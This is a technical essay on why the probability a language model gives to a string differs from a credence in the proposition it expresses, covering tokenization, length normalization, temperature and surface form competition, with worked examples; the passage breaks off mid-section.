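# The probability of a string and credence in the proposition it expresses

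## What a string's probability is and what a credence is

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every way the text could continue. Each probability applies to a string, which is a particular sequence of characters. People often read these probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence in what it writes, even though confidence applies to a proposition, which is what a sentence says regardless of its wording.

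Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose a model would answer it with these four strings at these probabilities. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| String | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| "Canberra." | 0.36 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 0.24 |
| "Sydney." | 0.08 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra." | 0.02 |

The remaining 0.30 goes to everything else the model could write, such as "Canberra, not Sydney." and "Melbourne." These numbers mean that someone who asked the question a thousand times, starting afresh each time, would get "Canberra." about 360 times.

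The probability of the likeliest string, 0.36, doesn't measure the model's credence that Canberra is the capital. If it did, the model's credence that Canberra is not the capital would be 0.64, yet 0.24 of that 0.64 is the probability of a sentence stating that it is. There is also no reason to pick 0.36 over 0.24, since both strings give the same answer. The hedged string's probability, 0.02, measures how often the model would word its answer that way, not the doubt expressed by "I'm not sure".

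Researchers do use string probabilities as a signal of doubt. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, built an uncertainty score for models that take in images, audio and video as well as text, and one ingredient of it is 1 minus the string probability, which they interpret as the model's relative doubt about a response. For "Canberra." that would be 0.64. They also point out the weakness: averaged over many responses, this ingredient cannot tell a model that wavers between different answers from one that merely varies its wording. (Their score has a second ingredient, based on how far apart the responses are in meaning, to make up for this.)

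The obvious repair is to add the probabilities of the strings that give the same answer. The sum is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, or 0.62 if the hedge counts. It is harder to tell whether such a sum behaves as a degree of confidence should, and we need some definitions first.

### How a model scores a string

A model works in tokens, the text pieces that make up its vocabulary: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next, and these probabilities sum to 1. To score a whole string, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and all the tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

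$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{end} \mid x, y)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.50 as the first token, the full stop 0.80 as the next, and stopping there 0.90. The probability of the string "Canberra." is then 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.36.

The factor for stopping is the probability of a special end-of-text token. Without it, the product is what *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines as a prefix probability, the chance that the output *begins* with the string. The 0.50 for "Canberra" covers "Canberra." and "Canberra, not Sydney.", but also "Canberra or Sydney, one of the two." One output can begin with several different prefixes, so prefix probabilities can add up to more than 1. Complete strings are mutually exclusive because each output is exactly one of them.

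Even with an end token, next-token probabilities may not define a probability distribution over finite strings. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives a toy model with two symbols, *a* and *b*, in which only another *b* can follow a *b*. The probabilities at each step sum to 1, but a string containing *b* never ends. Every finite string with a *b* in it therefore has probability 0, and the probability missing from the finite strings belongs to infinite ones. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, cite a proof that common language models avoid this pathological case.

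The user's settings are a more practical worry. A model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the software divides the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With logit $x_k$ and temperature $T$, token $k$ gets

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}.$$

Lowering the temperature from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.5$ squares every probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the first-token probabilities at $T = 1$ are 0.50 for "Canberra", 0.30 for "The", 0.10 for "Sydney", 0.05 for "I" and 0.05 for one other token. At $T = 0.5$, "Canberra" rises to 0.70 and "Sydney" drops to 0.03, though the model itself has not changed. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, treat this as a reason for caution. If a model has any confidence in anything, they argue, that confidence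 presumably sits in its trained weights, and a number that changes with the user's settings is a distorted sign of it. They suggest using the training temperature, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution without cutting off unlikely tokens. Unless qualified, "string probability" means the probability under those settings.

### Why length gets in the way

Every factor in the product is at most 1, so adding a token can never raise the product. Keeling and Street calculate that a sequence of fifty words, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014, or one in 70,000. A model can therefore assign a high probability to every word of an answer and almost none to the answer as a whole. Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, because very small products can underflow to zero. A long string can still be more probable than a different,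 shorter one. In the example, the long sentence about Canberra is three times as probable as "Sydney."

A common remedy is to take the average per token. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what a model knows back to its training data, scores candidate answers this way, by taking the $n$-th root of the product:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)^{1/n}.$$

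Here is what the root does to the four strings, with the end token counted as a step:

| String | Steps | Probability | Per-token average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Canberra." | 3 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 8 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| "Sydney." | 3 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra." | 13 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The averages add up to 2.72. The probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes cannot sum to more than 1, so these averages are not probabilities of the strings. They also don't reflect how often the model returns each string. The hedge now has a higher score than "Canberra.", even though the model would return "Canberra." eighteen times as often. A per-token average may still be useful for ranking answers, but it makes no sense to add up the averages of several wordings.

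Averaging over tokens also doesn't remove the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 8B, using random subsets of 2,000 items from translation, summarization and school-mathematics datasets. As outputs got longer, the model looked less confident by plain string probability but more confident by per-token measures. In translation, the quality of the output hardly varied with length, so neither trend reflected quality there. In mathematics, longer solutions were wrong more often, so some effect of length should be kept. The paper's fix is to fit a straight line to the scores as a function of length and subtract the line's prediction from each score. This improved the ranking of outputs, but the adjusted scores can be negative, so they aren't probabilities, and neither were the averages.

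*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) sorted the tokens of model responses by position and found that average log-probability rose steadily from the beginning of a response to the end, which explains the reversal. Once a model has written "The capital of Australia", for example, the word "is" has a very high probability, and a long answer contains many such words, which raise its average.

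### Propositions and credences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* uses a working definition on which propositions are the things people can share as objects of belief, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. It leaves open how finely to distinguish propositions, which philosophers dispute. "Canberra is the capital of Australia", "Australia's capital is Canberra" and the French translation of either all express the same proposition. The string "Canberra." is just a name with a full stop, and it expresses that proposition only as a reply to the question of what Australia's capital is.

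A credence, or degree of belief, is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that a proposition is true. If someone has a credence of 0.8 that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the 0.8 describes how confident they are, not the chance that some random process made Canberra the capital. Another person can have a credence of 0.3 in the same proposition without either of them being mistaken about any objective probability.

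Bets give the number a rough meaning. In the simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person whose credence in a claim is 0.75 should be willing to pay up to $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The link is loose, since some people hate betting. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies credences, holds that credences ought to obey the rules of probability. Three of those rules matter here.

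**Credences in a proposition and its negation should sum to 1.** The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. Under the betting rule, this person pays $75 for a ticket on the claim and $30 for a ticket against it. Exactly one ticket pays out $100, so the person spends $105 to get $100 back and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

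Credences in mutually exclusive propositions add. Australia has only one capital, so someone with a credence of 0.70 that it is Canberra and 0.20 that it is Sydney must have a credence of 0.90 that it is one or the other.

**A claim is never more probable than what it entails.** If there was intelligent life on Mars, there was life on Mars. The textbook chapter *Probability* uses example odds of 1:999 for intelligent life and 1:9 for life, which are probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1. It would be a mistake to give intelligent life the higher probability, because the probability of life is the sum of the probabilities of two exclusive cases, intelligent life and life without any intelligence, and neither can be negative. It follows that two claims that entail each other must get the same probability.

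String probabilities also obey these rules when read as the probabilities that the model will output particular strings, but they break the rules when read as credences in what the strings say. "Canberra." and "The capital of Australia is Canberra." make the same claim but have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.24. "Canberra or Sydney." follows from "Canberra.", so it should get at least as much credence, but hardly any model would write it. "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" could easily both have string probabilities below 0.001, with the rest of the probability on strings worded in other ways.

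Keeling and Street note that a model's output probabilities apply to tokens, which are units of syntax, and that it is at best unclear how to get from these probabilities to credences. They find it plausible that models have credences, understood as real mental states, but consider the evidence so far inconclusive. One can still check whether a number taken from a model behaves as a credence should without settling that question.

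### Entropy, calibration and coherence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

in bits. Two outcomes at 0.5 each give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. At 0.9 and 0.1 the terms are 0.137 and 0.332, so the entropy is about 0.47 bits. At 1 and 0 it is zero.

Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome has which probability. Putting 0.9 on Canberra and 0.1 on Sydney gives 0.47 bits, and so does putting 0.9 on Sydney and 0.1 on Canberra. Entropy does depend on what one counts as an outcome. A model that answers "Canberra." half the time and "It's Canberra." the other half has an entropy of 1 bit over strings and 0 bits over cities.

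A source of probabilities is calibrated if 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. Testing calibration therefore requires many claims. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If a model answers 60% of a quiz correctly, assigning 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Probabilities for logically related propositions are coherent with one another if they obey the rules above. Someone who assigns 0.9 to the proposition that Sydney is Australia's capital and 0.1 to its negation is coherent but badly wrong. The person who paid $105 for $100 was incoherent, and you can tell that without knowing what the claim was.

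### Base models and assistants

A model can give the same answer to a question quite different probabilities at different stages of its training. A base model has gone through only the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. This stage rewards it for matching the text it learns from, so if "Sydney." follows the question about Australia one time in ten in some kind of document, an ideal base model gives "Sydney." a probability of 0.10 in a document of that kind.

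Developers then train most models further as assistants. According to Wagner and Abend, they usually train the model on examples of instructions with helpful responses, then tune it toward responses that people prefer, typically using a second model that has learned to score responses as people would. Maximizing the expected score alone would put all the probability on the single best-scoring response. In practice, developers add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier distribution. Even with the penalty, this stage could raise the probability of "The capital of Australia is Canberra." from 0.24 to 0.95 because raters like full sentences, without adding any new information about Australia.

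### From token to truth

Getting from next-token probabilities to something like a credence takes four steps. The first, from tokens to text, must account for the fact that a string can usually be split into tokens in several ways, each with its own product of next-token probabilities. The second, from text to answer, identifies the answer in its wording, when different wordings compete for probability or when the model selects a letter from a list of options. The third, from answer to meaning, groups strings with the same meaning and adds up their probabilities, which requires deciding how to treat ambiguous strings and answers that differ in specificity. The fourth, from meaning to truth, is needed because the sum is still the probability that the model will output an answer with that meaning, which can be high even when the answer is unlikely to be true.

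## One text, many token sequences

There is usually more than one way to cut a string into tokens. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of six tokens: {a, ab, b, c, ca, cab}. With these tokens "cab" has four tokenizations: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. A model gives each of the four its own probability, and all four look the same to the reader. Suppose the probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

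| Tokenization | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| cab | 0.090 |
| ca/b | 0.006 |
| c/ab | 0.003 |
| c/a/b | 0.001 |

The model outputs "cab" with probability 0.100, the sum of the four. In general, for a string $S$,

$$P(S) = \sum_{T \to S} P(T),$$

where $T \to S$ means that the tokens of $T$ spell out $S$, and $P(T)$ is the usual product of next-token probabilities. Computing this sum is called marginalizing over tokenizations. Hardly anyone does it. Common practice is to run the tokenizer, which always returns the same tokens for the same string, and to score only that canonical tokenization. Here that would give 0.090.

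Most current models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. Its vocabulary starts as single characters, and an algorithm repeatedly adds a new token by merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text. To tokenize a string, the software splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. Common words end up as one or two tokens and rare words as more. Training text normally goes through the same procedure, so the model learns only from canonical tokenizations. It still assigns other tokenizations some probability, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities never returns exactly zero.

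### Why the sum is hard to compute

The number of possible tokenizations of a text grows exponentially with its length. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count more than $10^{267}$ tokenizations of their own abstract under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2.

A large number of tokenizations would not by itself rule out an exact sum. If each token's probability depended only on the token before it, software could process the text from left to right and reuse most of the computation across tokenizations. But in a language model, each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens, so splitting the first word differently changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

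Geh and colleagues prove that computing the sum is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof encodes logical formulas as strings. They spell out the encoding for a related problem, finding the most likely tokenization. The string is "abcabc…ddd…", and the vocabulary allows each "abc" to split as a/bc or ab/c. Each split sets one variable of the formula to true or false, and each "d" corresponds to one clause. An artificial model gives a "d" a high probability if the earlier splits satisfy its clause and a low one otherwise. Finding the most likely tokenization would then show whether the formula has a solution. The proof for the sum uses the same kind of encoding, and the string's total probability shows how many solutions there are.

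This is a worst-case result about models that can represent any pattern of probabilities. For a short answer, it is still possible to add up the probabilities of all the tokenizations. Chirkova and colleagues did so for strings of up to 25 characters, each with fewer than a million tokenizations.

### Estimating it by importance sampling

For longer texts, one can draw some tokenizations at random and correct for how likely each one was to be drawn. This is importance sampling. It needs a proposal, a distribution $Q$ over the tokenizations of $S$ that is easy to draw from. Since

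$$P(S) = \sum_{T \to S} Q(T)\,\frac{P(T)}{Q(T)},$$

the sum is the average of $P(T)/Q(T)$ over draws from $Q$.

If the proposal for "cab" gives 0.80 to cab, 0.10 to ca/b, and 0.05 each to c/ab and c/a/b, the ratios are 0.1125, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.02. Ten draws that give cab eight times, ca/b once and c/a/b once produce an estimate of (8 × 0.1125 + 0.06 + 0.02)/10 = 0.098, close to the true 0.100. The ratios vary less when the proposal is closer to the model's relative probabilities for the tokenizations. With a proposal of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, every ratio would be exactly 0.100 and one draw would be enough.

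Chirkova and colleagues therefore build the proposal out of the language model itself:

1. Split the text at spaces and line breaks into blocks, which are roughly words. (Very long words make several blocks.)
2. List the tokenizations of the first block, up to a limit of 128, and score each one with the model.
3. Rescale the scores to sum to 1 and draw one tokenization with those probabilities.
4. Do the same for the next block, given the tokens drawn so far, and so on to the end. Multiplying the rescaled probabilities of the draws gives $Q(T)$.
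5. Divide the model's probability for the whole token sequence, $P(T)$, by $Q(T)$.
6. Repeat this 30 times and average the ratios.

A text of ten words with four tokenizations each has about a million tokenizations, but one pass through this procedure scores only forty candidates, four for each word. The estimate is not exact because the procedure draws each word's tokenization without accounting for its effect on the words that follow.

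### How large the gap is

Chirkova and colleagues measured the gap in bits per character, where a text's bits per character are $-\log_2 P(S)$ divided by its number of characters. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, an English model released by OpenAI in 2019, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model. If the gap is $g$ bits per character, the full sum for a text of $n$ characters is $2^{gn}$ times the canonical score. The last column below gives this factor for an answer of 20 characters.

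| Model and text | Gap, bits per character | Gap, relative | Factor at 20 characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, news | 0.0028 | 0.30% | 1.04 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.0050 | 0.45% | 1.07 |
| GPT-2, transcribed speech | 0.0204 | 1.99% | 1.33 |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 0.0307 | 1.56% | 1.53 |
| BLOOM, French | 0.0008 | 0.10% | 1.01 |
| BLOOM, Urdu | 0.0088 | 1.00% | 1.13 |
| BLOOM, Basque | 0.0163 | 1.31% | 1.25 |

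A gap of half a percent is negligible for a short answer in ordinary prose, but its effect on the probability compounds with length. At the Wikipedia rate of 0.005 bits per character, a text of 3,600 characters has a gap of 18 bits, so its true probability is about 260,000 times its canonical score.

An earlier estimate of the effect is similar in size. Cao and Rimell (2021, *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*) trained their own models on English and German news and found gaps of up to 1.9%, with the largest on abstracts of scientific papers. Their percentages refer to perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per word, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. A 1.9% drop in perplexity is just under 0.03 bits per word, or roughly 0.005 bits per character.

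The gap varies widely around these averages. For about 90% of the blocks in the Wikipedia text, GPT-2 put more than 0.999 of the probability on the canonical tokenization. For 0.7% of them, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", it put less than half of the probability on that tokenization. The exact sums for short strings also vary. By the published figures, the true probability of "It's Friday today" is higher than its canonical score by about one part in 7,000, while that of "runspiration from quotes" is about 1.8 times its canonical score.

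Geh and colleagues likewise found that the sum was usually indistinguishable from the canonical score, with some striking exceptions. Google's Gemma model gives 0.518 of the probability of " tongueless" to the split tongue/less and 0.474 to the canonical split tong/uel/ess, which is much less natural. Scoring only the canonical version therefore understates the word's probability by a factor of 2.1. In their most extreme case, the canonical tokenization of a made-up word beginning with "Hyp" had 0.0004 of the word's probability, an understatement by a factor of 2,500.

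This matters when comparing two answers. If the candidate answers to a question about extinct amphibians are "Temnospondyls." and "Frogs.", canonical scoring can cut the first answer's score by more than half and barely change the second's.

### Where a word ends

GPT-family tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Canberra" and "Canberra" are different tokens. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", text normally continues with the token that includes the space. The token without it will have a very low probability, which reflects the missing space rather than the model's credence about Australia's capital.

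Marking only the beginnings of words has another consequence, which Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, work out. After "She saw the", the probability of the token " mark" also covers "marker", because the next token could be "er". To get the probability of the word, one has to multiply by the chance that the word stops there:

$$p(\text{mark} \mid c) = p(\text{token " mark"} \mid c)\times\frac{P(\text{new word or end next} \mid c, \text{" mark"})}{P(\text{new word or end next} \mid c)}.$$

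The denominator accounts for the possibility that the last word of the context $c$ could have continued, for example from "the" to "them". With invented values of 0.020 for the token's probability, 0.90 for the numerator and 0.99 for the denominator, the word's probability is about 0.018.

Pimentel and Meister reran two earlier analyses, one of reading times and one of word lengths, with the corrected formula. The correction changed the measurements by small but statistically significant amounts and did not change the conclusions. The problem does not arise when an answer is scored as a complete string, because the full stop and the end token in "Canberra." already exclude "Canberran". It does arise when someone uses the probability of the first token as the probability of the answer.

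### Where the prompt ends

A much larger error can occur when the prompt ends partway through a token. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2 the beginning of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned a probability of 0.98 to " one" as the next token. Adding a space to the end of the prompt reduced the probability of "one" to 0.0000005, and the most likely continuation then began with "ills". The tokenizer normally includes the space in the token " one", so the training data hardly ever contains a separate space followed by "one".

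More training doesn't cure this, as Phan, Havasi and colleagues show with a two-letter alphabet in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024). Suppose the tokens are A, B and AA, the tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits, and in the text the letter A is followed by B 40% of the time and by another A 60% of the time. The tokenizer turns two consecutive A's into AA, so the token A is always followed by B. A perfectly trained model given the token A will therefore predict B with probability 1, although the correct probability after the letter A is 0.40.

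The solution is to go back to a token that no later text could have changed. Suppose the prompt ends in "BA", and after the token B the model gives 0.20 to the token A, 0.30 to AA and 0.50 to B. The next letter is then A with probability 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. The next two letters are "AB" with probability 0.20, since the token A is always followed by B. Dividing 0.20 by 0.50 gives 0.40, the correct probability that B follows "BA". Phan and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm, which recovered the true probabilities on artificial sequences of A's and B's where direct prompting failed.

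Token healing, which takes less computation, deletes the last token of the prompt and makes the model generate a token that begins with the deleted characters. This fixes the proverb but fails on "Hello, worl". GPT-2's tokenizer splits the last word into " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l", but the model generates it again and goes on to write "worlwide".

Vieira and colleagues solve the problem in general by converting the model into one that predicts characters. They consider every token sequence that spells out the prompt, allowing the last token to run past the end of the prompt. "Hello, worl" has 36,608 of these sequences, but the one that ends in the token " world" accounts for 98% of their total probability. The probability of the next character is the total for the prompt followed by that character, divided by the total for the prompt alone. In practice, the algorithm keeps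 only the most likely sequences at each step. On four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the error levelled off once the algorithm kept about eight groups of sequences.

### How models handle unusual tokenizations

The proverb suggests that models break down when the tokens are unfamiliar, but other evidence points to a milder effect. Cao and Rimell found that a repeated word is much harder for the model to predict if its tokenization has changed. With plain random sampling, drawing a new tokenization each time a word occurred, instead of keeping one throughout the document, raised estimated perplexity on Wikipedia text from 61.1 to 63.4 in English and from 69.4 to 72.4 in German. On German web text, it rose from 207 to 220.

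Rare words probably also explain the differences between languages in Chirkova and colleagues' results. Basque and Urdu made up small shares of BLOOM's training data, so more of their words were rare in it, and the model would have learned a weaker preference for the canonical tokenization. French, with far more data, had a gap of 0.10%. Factors other than language also matter, since the gap on transcribed English speech was 1.99% for GPT-2 and 0.23% for BLOOM.

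Non-canonical tokenizations also carry usable information. Geh and colleagues had three models answer multiple-choice questions by scoring each answer with a weighted mixture of its canonical and non-canonical tokenizations. After they tuned the weight on separate questions, accuracy rose in eight of nine model-dataset combinations. The largest gain was from 30.8% to 34.0%, but most were about one percentage point or less. With 1,000 questions per test set, each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The mixture also gives non-canonical tokenizations more weight than the model does, so the gains are not evidence that the true sum predicts the right answer better than the canonical score does.

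### Whether non-canonical tokenizations should count

Phan and colleagues object to scoring models on tokenizations that never occur in training, since there is no reason to expect sensible probabilities for them. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further and treat any probability on such sequences as a mistake to be removed. They point out that canonical scores, summed over all strings, can total less than 1. Dividing every canonical score by $Z$, the probability that the model's output is canonical, restores a proper distribution.

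For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this saved about 1.4 bits per string, which implies a $Z$ of about 0.38. So well over half of the complete texts the model would generate without a prompt contain a non-canonical cut. This is compatible with the tiny gaps for single words, because if each of 1,000 words is independently canonical with probability 0.999, the whole text is canonical only 37% of the time. Geh and colleagues also saw the non-canonical share grow with length, and most of the non-canonical cases they examined were code or non-English text.

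Computing with $Z$ exactly is impractical during generation, so the paper on canonical encodings also tests a local version. At each step, this version blocks any token that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. This slightly changes the relative probabilities of strings, but it too improved the fit to held-out text for all six models tested. Another method builds the same restriction into the model and then fine-tunes the model.

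Summing gives the probability that the existing model will output a string, whereas restricting changes the model. The two can disagree for rare words: summing multiplies the canonical score of " tongueless" by 2.1, while dividing by $Z$ raises every string's score by the same factor without changing their ranking. String probability here means the chance that a given model produces a given string, so the sum is the right quantity.

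### The cost to a would-be credence

The correction for "Canberra." is likely to be far smaller than the increase from 0.36 to 0.60 that comes from including the full sentence. It can be worth computing when an answer contains a rare name or is in a language with little training data. For a short answer, one can usually list the tokenizations that matter and add up their probabilities.

Sampling avoids the sum. If someone draws a thousand answers and counts how many read "Canberra.", the count already includes every tokenization, because the software turns tokens into text before anyone counts. Sampling doesn't help with a stray space at the end of the prompt, because the space changes the distribution that the answers come from. That error can be enormous, but it is the easiest to avoid, either by ending the prompt where a token would naturally end or by using a character-level conversion.

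## Several wordings of one answer compete for probability

Counting every tokenization gives the right probability for a string, but a model can still spread one answer over many strings, such as "Canberra." and the full sentence about the capital. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and argued that it makes models look worse on multiple-choice tests than they are. If a model divides the right answer's probability between "computer" and "PC", a wrong answer with only one common wording can be more probable than either.

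A common way to run such a test is to compute the string probability of each option after the question and take the highest as the model's answer. The model never sees the list of options. Holtzman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model is much more likely to write "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which aren't on the list. The probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

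| String | On the list? | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Bathtub" | no | 0.400 |
| "A bathtub" | no | 0.250 |
| "Puddle" | yes | 0.030 |
| "Whirlpool bath" | yes | 0.010 |
| "Cup" | yes | 0.008 |
| "Coffee cup" | yes | 0.002 |

The other 0.30 goes to strings that mean something else. The three wordings for a bath add up to 0.66, which is 22 times the probability of "Puddle". Scoring only the listed strings nevertheless makes "Puddle" the model's answer, by 0.03 to 0.01. (Strictly, a whirlpool bath is one kind of bathtub, so the three strings count as one answer only for the purposes of this question.)

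Splitting doesn't always cause an error. "Canberra." at 0.36 still beats "Sydney." at 0.08, even though the full sentence takes 0.24. The right option ranks below a wrong one only when its wording gets a small enough share of the answer's probability. According to Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

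### Dividing out the wording

"Whirlpool bath" is an unlikely string after almost any question. Holtzman and colleagues therefore measure how much the question raises an option's probability, compared with a prompt that contains no question. They start from pointwise mutual information, which for a question $x$ and an option $y$ is

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} = \log\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}.$$

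The two forms are equal by Bayes' theorem. The practical difficulty is $p(y)$, the probability of the option with no context at all. Training doesn't prepare a model to score a loose fragment of text, and the estimates from GPT-2 and GPT-3 varied wildly. Holtzman and colleagues replace the missing context with a short string $d$ that is typical of the task, such as "? the answer is:". The resulting score, domain conditional PMI, is the logarithm of

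$$r(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid d)}.$$

Some algebra shows when this removes the effect of wording. Let $G_y$ be the meaning class of $y$, the set of all strings that give the same answer as $y$, and let $s_x(y)$ be the share of the class's probability that goes to $y$ itself after the question. Then $p(y \mid x) = s_x(y)\,P(G_y \mid x)$, and likewise for $d$. If the wording gets the same share after both prompts, the shares cancel:

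$$r(y) = \frac{s_x(y)\,P(G_y \mid x)}{s_d(y)\,P(G_y \mid d)} = \frac{P(G_y \mid x)}{P(G_y \mid d)}.$$

With invented values for the bare prompt, the ranking of the four options flips:

| Option | After the question | After "? the answer is:" | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Whirlpool bath" | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |
| "Puddle" | 0.030 | 0.00030 | 100 |
| "Coffee cup" | 0.002 | 0.00020 | 10 |
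| "Cup" | 0.008 | 0.00100 | 8 |

The shares may not be equal. For example, a question in formal English could raise the share of formal wordings, and then part of the effect of wording would remain.

### How much the correction helped

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3, using 16 test sets and no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, first with plain string probability and then with the correction.

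| Test | GPT-2, 125 million parameters | GPT-3, 2.7 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 16.4 → 32.4 | 17.2 → 42.8 | 33.2 → 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.5 → 36.4 | 33.2 → 44.7 | 61.0 → 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 20.1 → 28.2 | 21.6 → 30.5 | 40.2 → 45.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 61.0 → 62.8 | 68.4 → 74.4 | 85.2 → 89.2 |
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 63.6 → 67.1 | 53.7 → 72.3 | 63.6 → 71.4 |
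| HellaSwag (endings of short passages) | 28.6 → 29.1 | 34.5 → 34.2 | 57.6 → 53.5 |
| ARC Easy | 42.9 → 39.3 | 50.4 → 44.7 | 73.5 → 63.3 |

OpenBookQA has four options per question, so guessing would get about 25% right. The smaller models scored below that until the correction nearly doubled or more than doubled their scores. Compared with plain scoring, the per-token average and other methods, the correction had the best result or tied for it on 63% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model.

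Other scoring methods beat this correction on HellaSwag and ARC Easy. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd whatever comes before them. Dividing by the probability after a bare prompt removes that clue, while the per-token average keeps it and reached 77.2% with the largest model. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases, which the correction penalizes because they have a high probability to begin with.

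They also tried to show that competition had held the plain scores back. One COPA item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded." and "it was 3 AM." They reversed such items, so that the model scored the same string, "the bar closed.", after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". With only one string to score, different wordings of the options can't compete. In the original version of this item, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the option's log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, as they expected, the log-probability of "the bar closed." was about −12 with either wording.

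The results across the whole test only weakly support Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition was the main cause of the lower plain scores. Reversing the items raised plain accuracy for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. The largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, whereas the correction had raised it to 89.2%. Reversed sentences may read less naturally, which could hide some benefit.

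### Why the ratio cannot be a credence

A ratio of 1,000 is not a probability. Even if rescaled to sum to 1, the ratios of the listed options would not measure how confident the model is in each option.

Suppose a model is asked "What do plants take up through their roots?", with "Water" and "Sap" among the options. "Water" has a probability of 0.60 after the question and 0.02 after the bare prompt. The second figure is that high because "Water" answers many science questions. "Sap" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0005. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 30 for "Water" and 80 for "Sap". Rescaled over these two options, the ratios become 27% and 73%, although the model would write "Water" fifteen times as often. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a new kind of competition,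 in which a popular answer shared by many questions gets a lower score on each of them.

The ratio measures how much the question changes an option's probability, whereas a credence also depends on the option's starting probability. Multiplying the ratio by that starting probability, $p(y \mid d)$, gives back the string probability $p(y \mid x)$. Even when the wording cancels perfectly, a ratio of two class probabilities remains. This ratio ranks the options in the same order as their class probabilities only if the differences in their starting probabilities are small enough.

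Wiegreffe and colleagues also consider rescaling over every string the model could write, but reject this because there are far too many strings and models give unreliable probabilities to very rare ones.

### When competition cannot change the answer

Better accuracy after a correction doesn't prove that competition was the problem, since the correction also removes other biases. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore define the amount of competition directly, as the probability that goes to unlisted wordings of the listed options:

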